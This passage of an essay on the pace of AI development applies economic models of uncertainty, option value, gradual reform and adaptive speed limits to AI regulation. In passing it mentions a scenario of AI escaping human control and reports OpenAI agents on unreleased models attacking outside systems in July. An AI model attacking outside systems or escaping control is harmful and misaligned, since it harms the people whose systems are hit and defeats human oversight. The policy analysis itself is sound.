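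It is hard to calculate how much stronger the action should be, because each action changes what the decision-maker will believe when choosing the next one. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* (Wieland, 1998) solved the problem numerically for a central bank that is unsure how unemployment affects inflation. The best policy was noticeably bolder than Brainard's, even when uncertainty was fairly low, but it was still usually more cautious than a policy that ignored uncertainty. The exceptions came when uncertainty was very high and inflation was close to its target, because a cautious bank would then do too little to learn much.

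In a second study, *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning*, Wieland (1999) simulated the uncertainty that German policymakers faced after reunification. A bank that updated its estimates but never experimented to improve them could let money growth and inflation stay too high for a long time, as happened in Germany. A bank that also considered how much its actions would teach it kept inflation considerably more stable. But in a model where the public's behaviour depends on its expectations, the economists Lars Svensson and Noah Williams (2008) found that a central bank does worse by learning in some cases, partly because they assumed that the public learns the same things.

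A government could experiment with slowing AI progress, for example by substantially limiting research computing power for six months and seeing how much progress slows. It might learn nothing from a very mild limit, because progress varies from one half-year to the next anyway. This is a reason for a limit strong enough to have a visible effect, with a set end date. It is also a reason not to introduce several restrictions at once if the aim is to find out what each one does, although combining them might control progress better in the meantime.

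Someone could equally propose an experiment with faster progress, to learn how dangerous more capable models are. In Wieland's models both experiments would be legitimate, because a bank that moves too far can correct the mistake in a later period. A temporary limit on computing power has drawbacks, but companies could resume their work once it ended. If a more capable model escaped human control, there might be no later period in which to use the information.

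### Planning for the worst case

The arguments so far assume that the planner can put probabilities on what might happen. In robust control, which doesn't require probabilities, the planner lists the possibilities, works out how badly each policy could turn out, and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

*Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) explains the method with a puzzle about a hiker. The hiker has walked one mile into a forest from a straight road, taken a nap, and forgotten which way he came. He could walk a mile in any direction and then circle his starting point until he met the road, which might take up to 7.28 miles. Another route guarantees that he will reach the road within 6.40 miles, the lowest maximum of any route. He can choose it without knowing how likely the road is to lie in any particular direction.

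Early users of robust control in economics mostly concluded that central banks should respond more strongly when they are unsure of their model. Onatski and Stock found this in most cases in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*. Barlevy showed that the result came from the particular problems these researchers had chosen, and was not a general feature of planning for the worst, as some economists had thought. The same method could also recommend caution or even doing nothing.

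Suppose the tenant's flat is ten degrees too cold, and she knows only the range of a notch's possible effects. She wants to minimize her largest possible miss. If a notch adds between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees, she should turn the valve ten notches, just as she would if she knew that each notch added exactly one degree. She would miss by five degrees at either extreme, and any other setting would make one of these misses larger. If the range is 0.5 to 2.5 degrees, she should turn it only 6.7 notches, because a notch could exceed one degree by more than it could fall short. If the range is 0.5 to 1.1 degrees, the reverse is true, and she should turn it 12.5 notches. Uncertainty can thus make her act less, more or the same, depending on how far the range extends on each side of one degree.

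If she cannot rule out that turning the valve up will cool the flat, she should leave it alone. Her best choice changes abruptly, from almost ten notches when the possible effect ranges from 0.01 to 2 degrees per notch to none when it ranges from −0.01 to 2. In the second case, leaving the valve alone instead of turning it almost ten notches reduces her worst possible miss by about a tenth of a degree, but she gives up an almost perfect result if a notch happens to add one degree. Brainard's tenant would have taken a small step in either case, as long as the average effect was in the right direction.

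This makes robust control an unreliable argument for pacing, since it can recommend either extreme. A worst-case planner who treats capability growth as the policy instrument, and cannot rule out that any growth does more harm than good, would choose a halt in this model. If the instrument is regulation instead, the planner would choose none unless they could rule out that it would make things worse by driving development into secrecy.

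Worst-case planning can favour strong action for reasons other than pessimism. Barlevy illustrates this with a simplified version of earlier work by Thomas Sargent, in which a central bank does not know how long shocks last. Suppose that between 0.2 and 0.8 of one period's shock carries over to the next. A bank that knew the figure was 0.5 would plan to offset half of the last shock. A bank that planned for the worst case would offset 0.57 of it. A bank that thought 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely and minimised its expected loss would offset 0.64. Both uncertain banks offset more than the bank that knew the figure because mistakes do more damage when shocks last longer.

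Marc Giannoni's work, in Barlevy's simplified version, shows that a policy can be more aggressive about one goal and less aggressive about another. Suppose a central bank wants to keep both inflation and output near their targets, and a shock is about to push inflation up by three points. If giving up one point of output lowers inflation by one point, and the bank cares equally about both, it should let inflation rise by 1.5 points. Now suppose that giving up a point of output might lower inflation by only half a point. In the worst case, the bank gives up a lot of output for a small reduction in inflation, so it should protect output more and let inflation rise by 2.4 points.

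Schnabel described her path of determination as the robust control approach, and the bad outcome she had in mind was entrenched inflation. What counts as "aggressive" depends on the outcome feared, so someone who most feared a deep recession could have used the same method to argue for smaller interest rate rises.

In the AI debate, people fear outcomes that call for opposite policies. The table gives invented losses for three policies in three worlds. In the first, fast progress leads to AI that people cannot control. In the second, AI is safe and its main effect is to cure diseases, so more people die if it is delayed. In the third, a hostile state takes the lead if others slow down.

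| Policy | Loss if AI escapes control | Loss if AI is safe and cures are delayed | Loss if a rival takes the lead | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pacing | 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Halt | 10 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

A planner who considers only the loss of control should choose a halt, while one who considers only delayed cures, or only the rival, should choose full speed. Both could describe themselves as acting decisively against the worst case. A planner who takes all three worlds seriously should choose pacing, which has the lowest maximum loss. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is how much worse a policy does in a given world than the best policy for that world. With these numbers, his rule also favours pacing.

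Pacing is the best option here because it avoids most of the danger of full speed. If it still carried a loss of 95 in the first world, its worst case and largest regret would both be worse than a halt's, and the halt would be the better choice under both rules. Someone who doubts that an extra year or two would make advanced AI much safer should expect roughly this result.

Critics of robust control object that a very unlikely possibility can determine the policy. Barlevy replies that if nobody can assign probabilities, nobody can show that the worst case is unlikely, and that how much to guard against it is a matter of taste. The choice of which possibilities to include is harder to defend. The hiker knows that the road is one mile away and is unsure only of its direction. Economists usually start from a standard model, include others close to it, and can exclude any that past data clearly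 contradict. Data on AI exclude far less, because nobody has yet observed a superintelligent system or a world that tried to stop one.

Christopher Sims thought policymakers should use probabilities even when these are only personal judgements, but he still saw a use for robust control. Policymakers could work out which beliefs would justify the worst-case policy, then ask whether their own beliefs were at all similar. In the table, for example, if the second and third worlds are equally likely, pacing has the lowest expected loss when the probability of the first world is between about 29 and 60 per cent. Full speed does better below that range, and a halt does better above it.

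## Waiting for information before an irreversible step

A planner who expects better estimates next year has a reason to delay any irreversible step. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives *option value*. Two papers introduced the idea. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) discussed the development of wild land, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

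### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government can license a genetically modified crop this spring or next spring. The crop would bring benefits worth 4 in its first year. There is a 75 per cent chance that it is harmless, in which case it will bring benefits worth another 20 from next year onwards. Otherwise, it will damage wild plants over that same period, a loss of 40. Once farmers have planted the crop, it will spread, and nobody can recall it.

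Licensing the crop now has an expected value of 4 + 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 9. Licensing it next spring loses the first year's benefit of 4, which reduces the expected value to 5. Suppose, however, that laboratory tests will show by next spring whether the crop is harmful. A government that waits can then license the crop if it is harmless and reject it otherwise, which has an expected value of 0.75 × 20 = 15.

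| Situation | License now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reveal nothing | 9 | 5 |
| The tests reveal the truth, and nobody can recall the crop | 9 | 15 |
| The tests reveal the truth, and farmers can stop growing the crop | 19 | 15 |

Waiting is the better choice only in the middle row. If the tests reveal nothing, the government loses a year's benefit and faces the same gamble next spring. If farmers can stop growing the crop, the government can license it now, collect the 4, and withdraw the licence if the tests go badly.

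*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) defines option value as how much the prospect of learning adds to the value of waiting. Here it is 15 − 5 = 10, so the government should license the crop now only if the first year's benefit is above 10. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that investment economists instead use the term for the net advantage of waiting when learning is possible, which here is 15 − 9 = 6.

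Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test gives the right answer with probability *q* whether or not the crop is harmful, waiting is worth 25*q* − 10, which beats licensing now only if the test is right more than 76 per cent of the time. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time is worthless, because the government would do just as well without it. It may also be possible to recall the crop, so even with a perfect test, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that recall will prove impossible is more than 40 per cent. The government could also pay for a way of recalling the crop, such as seeds that produce sterile plants. A reliable method would be worth up to 4, because it would raise the value of the best plan from 15 to 19.

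Certainty equivalence fails in this example because no later action can offset the release of the crop. A government that replaces the uncertain future with its average will license the crop too early. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker.

Fisher and Hanemann give a partly realistic example with larger sums. In the 1970s, a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, found a wild perennial relative of corn that resists several major corn viruses. Suppose a planner had to decide before the discovery whether to develop the land. Under Fisher and Hanemann's assumptions, the expected future benefits of development were $3.1 billion and those of preservation were under $0.8 billion. The option value was still $328 million, so the planner should have developed the land only if the immediate benefits of development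 exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

In its simplest form, option value is an argument for a temporary halt rather than for going slowly. Fisher and Hanemann assume that benefits grow in proportion to the area developed, which makes the best first step all or nothing. If the government licensed the crop for half the country's fields, and both harm and benefit were half as large, the plan would be worth 12, halfway between the 9 from licensing every field now and the 15 from waiting. The government should therefore license no fields until the results arrive.

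The tests must also be able to reveal the danger without anyone planting the crop. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information. Its example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

### When expected learning lowers caution

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that the prospect of better information should make people more careful in the meantime only in special cases. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had made it seem that this was always true. Epstein's test considers how much a little more early action, such as one more tonne of emissions or one more dollar of savings, is worth to someone deciding later, which depends on what that person then believes. Learning replaces one middling belief with a range of possible, more extreme ones. If the extra action is worth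 less on average across that range than at the middling belief, the prospect of learning is a reason to do less of it now. If it is worth more, that prospect is a reason to do more.

One of Epstein's examples is a saver who will find out next year what return her savings can earn. Saving more now keeps more options open. If she is willing to shift spending between years, the prospect of learning makes her save more, so that she can take advantage of a high return. If she wants to spend about the same every year, it makes her save less, because she knows she will be able to plan her later spending better and spends some of that gain now.

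Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found the same tension in a problem closer to pollution. People consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much they consume over two periods. Before the second period, researchers will report on its toxicity. The report will help people choose better later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But later consumption will also vary more depending on the findings, which makes the future riskier and gives people a reason to hold back now.

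Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this *relative risk aversion*. When it is 1, people who become 1 per cent richer value an extra dollar about 1 per cent less. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for the most commonly used family of preferences, better information lowers early consumption if relative risk aversion is below 1, raises it if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is 1. Published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100.

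They then calculated an example in which each unit consumed does either 0.8 or 1.15 units of damage, with equal probability, and a report can shift these odds to 70 to 30 in either direction. With relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of the report lowers the best early consumption from 10 to 4. If people also cannot remove the toxin, the best level falls below 2. With relative risk aversion of 2, the prospect of a report makes people consume more early on, and irreversibility reduces early consumption, but not always by enough to offset that increase.

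Economists still disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the conditions found by Gollier and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary for learning to favour caution, so caution can be right even where the conditions fail. They accept the exception for savers. In their simulations, it comes from an unwillingness to shift consumption between years, not from a dislike of risk. They consider this a special case, because the usual way of valuing an investment is to add up its discounted benefits. Gollier and Treich, in a later chapter on the precautionary principle, still concluded that preserving flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because other effects work against it.

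For AI, the adding-up case is probably the better guide when the stakes are money or lives saved, since a life saved in 2030 counts for about as much as one saved in 2029. But expecting to know more in two years is not enough on its own to justify holding back now.

### Two steps that nobody can undo

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions can be irreversible too. A country that replaces its coal plants cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) compares this sunk spending, which is a reason to wait before cutting emissions, with the lasting effect of emissions, which is a reason to cut them early.

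Suppose replacing the plants costs 20 whenever the country does it. There is an even chance that the climate is sensitive, in which case the plants will do damage worth 10 this decade and 40 later. Otherwise they do no damage. If nobody will learn whether the climate is sensitive, the country should replace the plants now, because waiting has an expected cost of 25 whether or not it replaces them later. If scientists will have the answer in ten years, the country should wait, because the expected cost of waiting falls to 15, made up of 5 in damage this decade and 10 for the even chance of having to spend 20. But if this decade's emissions would do more than 20 of damage in a sensitive climate, the country should replace the plants now even though the answer is coming.

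The lasting effect of emissions creates less option value than one might expect. A country that has emitted too much can usually make up for it by emitting less later. Gollier and colleagues point out that it has lost an option only if it would later want to emit less than zero. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his test does not determine whether learning should raise or lower early cuts.

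The lasting emissions and sunk spending in the climate problem both have counterparts in AI, though the comparison is an inference. Models that others have copied and systems that have escaped control are like lasting emissions. Deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented are like sunk spending, and so is a technical lead that a country gives up and may never regain.

In the crop example, if a year's delay permanently lost the country 40 per cent of the crop's later benefits, waiting would be worth only 9, the same as licensing now. If the loss were any greater, licensing now would be better, even with a perfect test on the way. Supporters and opponents of pacing can therefore both appeal to irreversibility, and deciding between them requires comparing the permanent losses from going ahead with those from waiting.

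AI regulation involves a similar choice. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should make radical efforts to keep options open. Governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, or lose the ability to govern the technology if they act too late. The paper therefore recommends building governance capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI. The July open letter's request for pacing tools follows the same logic. Like sterile seeds, a tested way of slowing AI has value before anyone uses it, and it reduces the need to decide today how fast AI should go.

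### Reform in stages or all at once

After communism collapsed, governments in Eastern Europe had to decide whether to free prices, sell state firms and open their borders all at once, in a "big bang", or one at a time. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government that chooses the speed and order of reforms without knowing how they will turn out. They found that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that a government should order its reforms so that each one creates supporters for the next.

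An invented example shows how being able to retreat early can make gradualism better. A complete reform is equally likely to work or fail. It is worth 30 if it works, and if it fails it does such severe harm that it has to be undone. Undoing the complete reform costs 12. Undoing only the first stage costs 4, and that stage is enough to show whether the whole reform will work. Going in stages costs another 2, because a half-reformed economy runs badly. Reforming all at once is therefore worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 12 = 9, and reforming gradually is worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 4 − 2 = 11.

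The advantage of gradual reform grows when success is less likely. With a 25 per cent chance of success, the big bang has an expected value of −1.5 and voters would reject it, while the gradual reform is still worth 2.5. People will try a reform they would otherwise refuse if they can easily reverse it.

Gradualism also makes it easier to abandon a reform that would have worked. Van Wijnbergen (1991), in *Should Price Reform Proceed Gradually or in a "Big Bang"?*, described how this could happen when governments free prices slowly. Traders who expect higher prices next month hoard their goods, the shops empty, and voters conclude that the reform has failed. In the invented example, the big bang becomes the better choice if voters mistake a good reform for a bad one after its first stage more than about 12 per cent of the time.

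According to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, both big-bang and gradualist reformers wanted their changes to last. Supporters of the big bang hoped that speed would constrain the next government, while gradualists hoped to build enough support at each stage to pass the next. Firms may delay investment after a big bang until they see whether the reforms will survive. Dewatripont and Roland argued in a 1993 version of their paper that in that case gradual reform can bring more investment, which makes the reform harder to reverse.

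For AI, the lesson depends on what counts as the reform. If the reform is the spread of AI, stages help only when a government or company can easily reverse them. A company can switch off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. If the reform is regulation, a modest first rule could give some groups, such as auditors and companies that already comply, a reason to support stronger ones. But a rush of training runs before a tighter limit takes effect could do the same damage as empty shops, if it convinced the public that limits do not work.

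### Adopting a technology while learning its dangers

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied the logic of waiting to AI. In their model, every sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, such as mass disinformation or crippling cyberattacks. If it does, each sector that has switched suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some of them cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come.

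Let *O* and *N* be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, growing at rates *g* and *h*, and let *r* be the rate at which people discount the future. The current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind is *p*. If it is, the disaster arrives at a yearly rate *λ*, and a sector that has switched is then stuck with probability *η*. The damage is *δ* times the sector's new output. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, and *δ* is at least 1, the sector should switch when

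*N* − *O* > *pλη* · [ *O* / (*r* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)·*N* / (*r* − *h*) ].

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the yearly chance that a disaster traps the sector, multiplied by what it would then lose. That loss is all the output it would have had from the old technology, plus the amount by which damage exceeds output from the new one.

The sectors differ in *δ*, so the least dangerous should switch first, and the others should follow as *p* falls and the new technology improves. If every sector were equally dangerous, they would all wait and then switch on the same day under the same formula, which would be a halt followed by full speed. Gradual adoption is best in this model because some uses of AI are more dangerous than others, which is a reason for an intermediate pace that the simple crop example could not provide.

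Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result with an example in which the new technology has a 20 per cent initial chance of being the disastrous kind. The disaster would arrive after 20 years on average and do damage worth one to five times output, and the chance of being stuck is 50 per cent. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

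A better technology should therefore spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage it could do grows faster, along with its capabilities. And when future output is growing almost as fast as people discount it, a few years' delay sacrifices little output compared with everything still to come. If a sector is stuck with the technology, its total discounted excess damage is the yearly excess damage times 1/(*r* − *h*), a factor of about 71 with slow growth and 500 with fast growth.

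The faster technology leads at first. With these numbers, its first users should switch after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower one, because it soon becomes clearly better than the old technology. Adoption of the slower one overtakes it after about 22 years, when each has reached about 7 per cent of sectors. In both cases adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

The initial delay is partly due to the assumption that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so waiting sacrifices no output at first. If the new technology were more than 25 per cent more productive from the beginning, the least dangerous sectors should adopt it at once. The most dangerous sectors should still wait, however productive the technology was, because their potential damage would grow with its productivity.

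The result also depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. But any chance of large damage justifies a longer delay, even when the expected damage is small.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They could also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation might ruin a democracy while making money for a social media platform, so one of the most dangerous uses could be among the first. A tax on using the technology could correct both problems if it varied by sector. If a sector's companies would ignore damage equal to their whole output, the right initial tax would be about 36 per cent of output with slow growth and 250 per cent with fast growth. A uniform tax could slow adoption but not change its order. To change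 the order, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

Some features of the model fit the worst fears about AI poorly. In the model, damage falls only on sectors that have adopted the technology, so holding some back protects them, whereas human extinction would end every sector's output. The model also assumes that confidence grows with time, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans, and separately Koh and Sanguanmoo, have since modelled technologies whose dangers are discovered through development or use. At the rate Acemoglu and Lensman assume, two years without a disaster would lower the 20 per cent probability only to about 18 per cent, so the extra year or two that Amodei wants would have to be valuable mainly for the safety research done in that time.

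The model's largest limitation as a guide to pacing is that it covers adoption but not frontier development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it, and it does no harm until somebody does, however capable it becomes. Taken literally, this supports letting laboratories advance quickly while hospitals, banks and power grids wait to adopt the technology. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems in July were running on unreleased models, so frontier development can do harm before any other sector adopts its products.

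One could extend the model by treating AI research as a separate and particularly dangerous sector. This would imply that AI research should be among the last sectors to adopt new AI models, after a long wait. But the formula would no longer give the right length for that wait, because using better models in AI research would also raise *h*, the growth rate that every other sector's decision depends on.

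## Learning that comes only from building and using AI

Laboratory tests could settle the question in the crop example, but some dangers appear only when people use a technology. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once millions of them use it. Economists call learning through use *learning by doing*, as opposed to *learning by waiting*, where information arrives with time alone. If people can learn about AI only by building and using it, pausing delays the benefits without helping them learn anything.

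### Using AI to find out whether it is harmful

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) works out what this means for the best speed of adoption. In the model, a planner decides how much of the economy should adopt AI this year and next. Adoption brings a known benefit, but if AI turns out to be harmful, the damage exceeds the benefit. The chance that anyone notices the harm this year equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so it rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

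Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 a year and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25 per cent. At 28 per cent, a year of full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12. But that year also reveals whether AI is harmful. Provided people can stop using AI, they will do so if it is harmful and gain another 1 the next year if it is not, which gives the second year an expected value of 0.72. The two years together are worth −0.12 + 0.72 = 0.60, so the planner should choose full adoption despite expecting a loss in the first year. This remains true until the chance of harm reaches 40 per cent.

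When adoption is reversible, an intermediate pace is never optimal in this model. Halving adoption halves the chance of discovering the harm, so a planner who finds a trial worthwhile wants the largest one possible.

The answer changes if those who adopt AI cannot give it up, because a warning is then useful only to people who have not yet adopted AI. Since the warning comes from adopters and only the others can act on it, the value of learning is proportional to the share of people who have adopted multiplied by the share who have not. This product is greatest when half have adopted. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first year, using the same invented numbers.

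| How people learn about the harm | Can they undo adoption? | Best adoption if the chance of harm is 20% | Best adoption if it is 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 67% | 43% |
| From laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

The last row assumes that a year of tests would catch harmful AI more than a third of the time. Laboratory tests represent the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. As in the crop example, these tests justify a delay only when adoption is irreversible. Learning by doing makes a pessimistic planner bolder and, if adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner more cautious. In that case, an intermediate pace can be best even if all uses of AI are equally dangerous.

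Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, says that learning by doing turns the precautionary argument "on its head" and leaves no reason to delay. That is too strong, because if adoption is irreversible, the planner in the 20 per cent column should hold back a third of it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for general readers, Gans (2024) recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

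Gans's argument concerns how widely people use AI, so it is a weaker objection to pacing than it may seem. Governments could slow the growth of frontier capabilities while hospitals, schools and businesses adopted existing models as fast as they liked, and everyone would keep learning from that use. The harms Gans has in mind are also mostly familiar, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. The objection applies to pacing only where the dangers of more capable models cannot be studied in weaker ones.

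### Testing on a few people first

Gans assumes that the thousandth user reveals as much as the first. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that the first users reveal the most, just as a few hundred patients in a drug trial may be enough to expose a common side effect. This second assumption makes small trials much more attractive.

Suppose the chance of harm is 50 per cent, with the same benefit and damage as before. In Gans's version, nobody should adopt AI, even if they could stop later. Now suppose the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of people who take part. A trial on 6.25 per cent of the population then has a one in four chance of revealing the truth. Its expected loss is 0.0625 and the expected benefit of what it may reveal is 0.125, so it is worthwhile.

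An unregulated developer would often choose too large a trial, because it bears only part of the harm and may be too optimistic. Making it pay for any damage does not solve this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. A tax set in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would then pretend to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend two stages of approval, with limits that work whatever the developer privately believes. The regulator first permits either full release or only a trial of a set size. After a trial, it uses the results to approve or withdraw the product.

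When "Gradualism under Uncertainty and the Pace of AI Development" was first presented, many people thought it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, which the paper cites as an example of such a release.

The argument for small trials depends on two assumptions that may fail for frontier AI. The first is that developers can reverse a release. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a single final decision in which testing has no role, although in Gans's model people can still learn of dangers from others who have adopted irreversibly. The second is that harm grows with the number of users, so small trials are safe, but the OpenAI agents behind July's attack had no public users.

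### A speed limit for technology

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combined learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. A company chooses how the level of its technology changes over time. The level may mean how capable the technology is or how widely people use it. Because the technology is irreversible, the level can rise or stay the same but never fall.

The company can learn by raising the technology's level or by keeping it constant and waiting. Raising it risks making a dangerous technology permanent, while waiting delays the benefits. The two kinds of learning can interact, because some side effects may become visible only after the technology has been at a high level for a long time.

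The technology is either good or bad for society, and every increase in the level adds to the gain or the loss. The company may receive an outsized share of the benefits or bear too little of the harm. It knows at least as much as the regulator about whether the technology is good, and the regulator does not know what else the company has learned.

An invented example with three years and four levels shows what the regulator should do. The table gives the value to society of spending a year at each level.

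| Level | Value if the technology is safe | Value if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 |

The technology has a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. If it is, people may not trace the harm to it at first. They can learn about the danger only at level 1 or above, where evidence of it has a 50% chance of coming to light each year.

Going straight to level 3 has an expected value of ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 18 = 0, the same as never starting. A regulator in control of the technology could do better by spending the first year at level 1. If no evidence of danger appears that year, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 20 per cent, and the regulator should move to level 2. After a second year without such evidence, the chance falls to 11 per cent, and the regulator should move to level 3. If evidence of danger does appear, the technology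 should stay at its current level, since it cannot go back. This plan has an expected value of about 2.1. Moving up one level each year regardless of the evidence would have an expected value of only 0.7, so most of the gain comes from being able to stop.

An *adaptive speed limit* turns this plan into a rule for the company. The regulator caps the level at 1 in the first year, raises the cap after each quiet year, and freezes it after bad news. The company pays no tax or penalty for activity below the cap. Without the cap, a company that received all the benefits but bore only a quarter of the harm would go straight to level 3.

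Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule offers a better guarantee. They judge each rule by its worst result for society across every way the company might learn and every preference of the kind described above. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the regulator's own best plan, so in the example no rule can guarantee more than 2.1. The cap achieves 2.1 when the company always goes as far as the cap allows. It remains to check whether society could do worse if the company went more slowly.

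The company is keener to advance than society is because it bears only a quarter of the harm. Going from level 2 to level 3 in the last year brings society a benefit of 1 if the technology is safe and an extra harm of 3 if it is dangerous. Society should therefore want this step only if the chance of danger is below 25 per cent, while the company wants it at any chance below 57 per cent. If the company stays at level 2 when the cap allows level 3, it must have private evidence that the chance of danger is above 57 per cent, so staying is better for society too.

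The company might also go slowly for a while to see what information emerges. Relative to the harm avoided, the company loses at least as much from delay as society does. So if waiting is worthwhile for the company, it is also worthwhile for everyone else.

The cap will sometimes hold back a company that has good private evidence that its technology is safe. The regulator has to accept this because it cannot distinguish such a company from one that is merely optimistic. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studied this problem in an earlier model in which learning came mainly from development. It showed that taxing development without capping it could lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. In the worst case, each step without a disaster makes the company just confident enough to continue when society would want it to stop.

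The 2026 paper's second theorem shows that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would keep to, ignoring payments that don't change anyone's behaviour. The regulator would keep to it in the sense that, at every later point and whatever has happened, no replacement would do at least as well in every case and better in some. The theorem assumes that the technology has a finite number of levels.

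A bonus for reaching the cap shows why other rules fail. The guarantee would still hold, because the company could not go beyond the regulator's plan. But the bonus might persuade a company with worrying private evidence to advance when it had reason to hold back, so the regulator would want to cancel the bonus once work had begun.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems establish the form of the rule but not how slow it should be. The cap depends on how likely the regulator thinks danger is and how much harm it thinks is possible. In the three-year example, pacing is the best policy only if the regulator initially puts the chance of danger between about 14 and 54 per cent. Below that range, the regulator should set the cap at level 3 immediately, which amounts to full speed, and above it, the regulator should never let the technology leave level 0.

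The right cap depends as much on how people learn as on how dangerous they think the technology is. Suppose the initial chance of danger is 60 per cent. If evidence comes only from using the technology, the cap should stay at zero, because the regulator will get no new evidence. If laboratory research is just as likely to expose the danger while the technology is at level 0, the cap should be zero for two years and then rise to level 2 if researchers have found nothing. An adaptive speed limit can therefore be a permanent halt, a temporary pause, a gradual advance or no restriction at all, so someone who wants a halt can accept both theorems.

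The worst-case guarantee protects the regulator against ignorance of what the company knows and wants, but not against being wrong about the danger. The regulator must still start with a probability that the technology is bad, which is the number people in the AI debate disagree about most.

The model assumes that a technology is either good at every level or bad at every level, which doesn't match some fears about AI. Many people who worry about superintelligence think that today's AI systems are useful and that much more capable ones could be disastrous. In the model, a technology that benefits people at level 1 is also safe at level 3, so a quiet period at a low level is good evidence about higher ones. If the danger begins only at a certain level, years of safe use below it may reveal very little. Koh and Sanguanmoo extended the main result of their 2024 paper to more than two possibilities,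 but the 2026 theorems cover only two.

The model also rules out companies that are more reluctant than society. Suppose an AI system has an 80 per cent chance of bringing society benefits of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of doing harm of 10. Society expects to gain 6. A company that received a tenth of the benefits but had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose 1.2, and would hold the system back. As Gans points out, economists who study innovation usually worry that development will be too slow. If that were true of AI, a company moving slower than the cap could harm society, and the regulator would need something other than a cap. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out rivals that the cap does not cover.

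Finally, the regulator has to observe the level of the technology. It could count the computing operations a company uses to train a model, but better methods let companies get more capability from the same computing power. If the cap is on capability itself, someone has to measure it, including in unreleased models.

### Was the 2023 call for a pause premature?

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, in hindsight, the proposal "seems premature", because more powerful models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

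This version of the paper came out on 2 June 2026, the month before the OpenAI agents' attack. The attack did too little damage to refute the paper's claim about significant harm, but it makes the record look less reassuring than it did in June.

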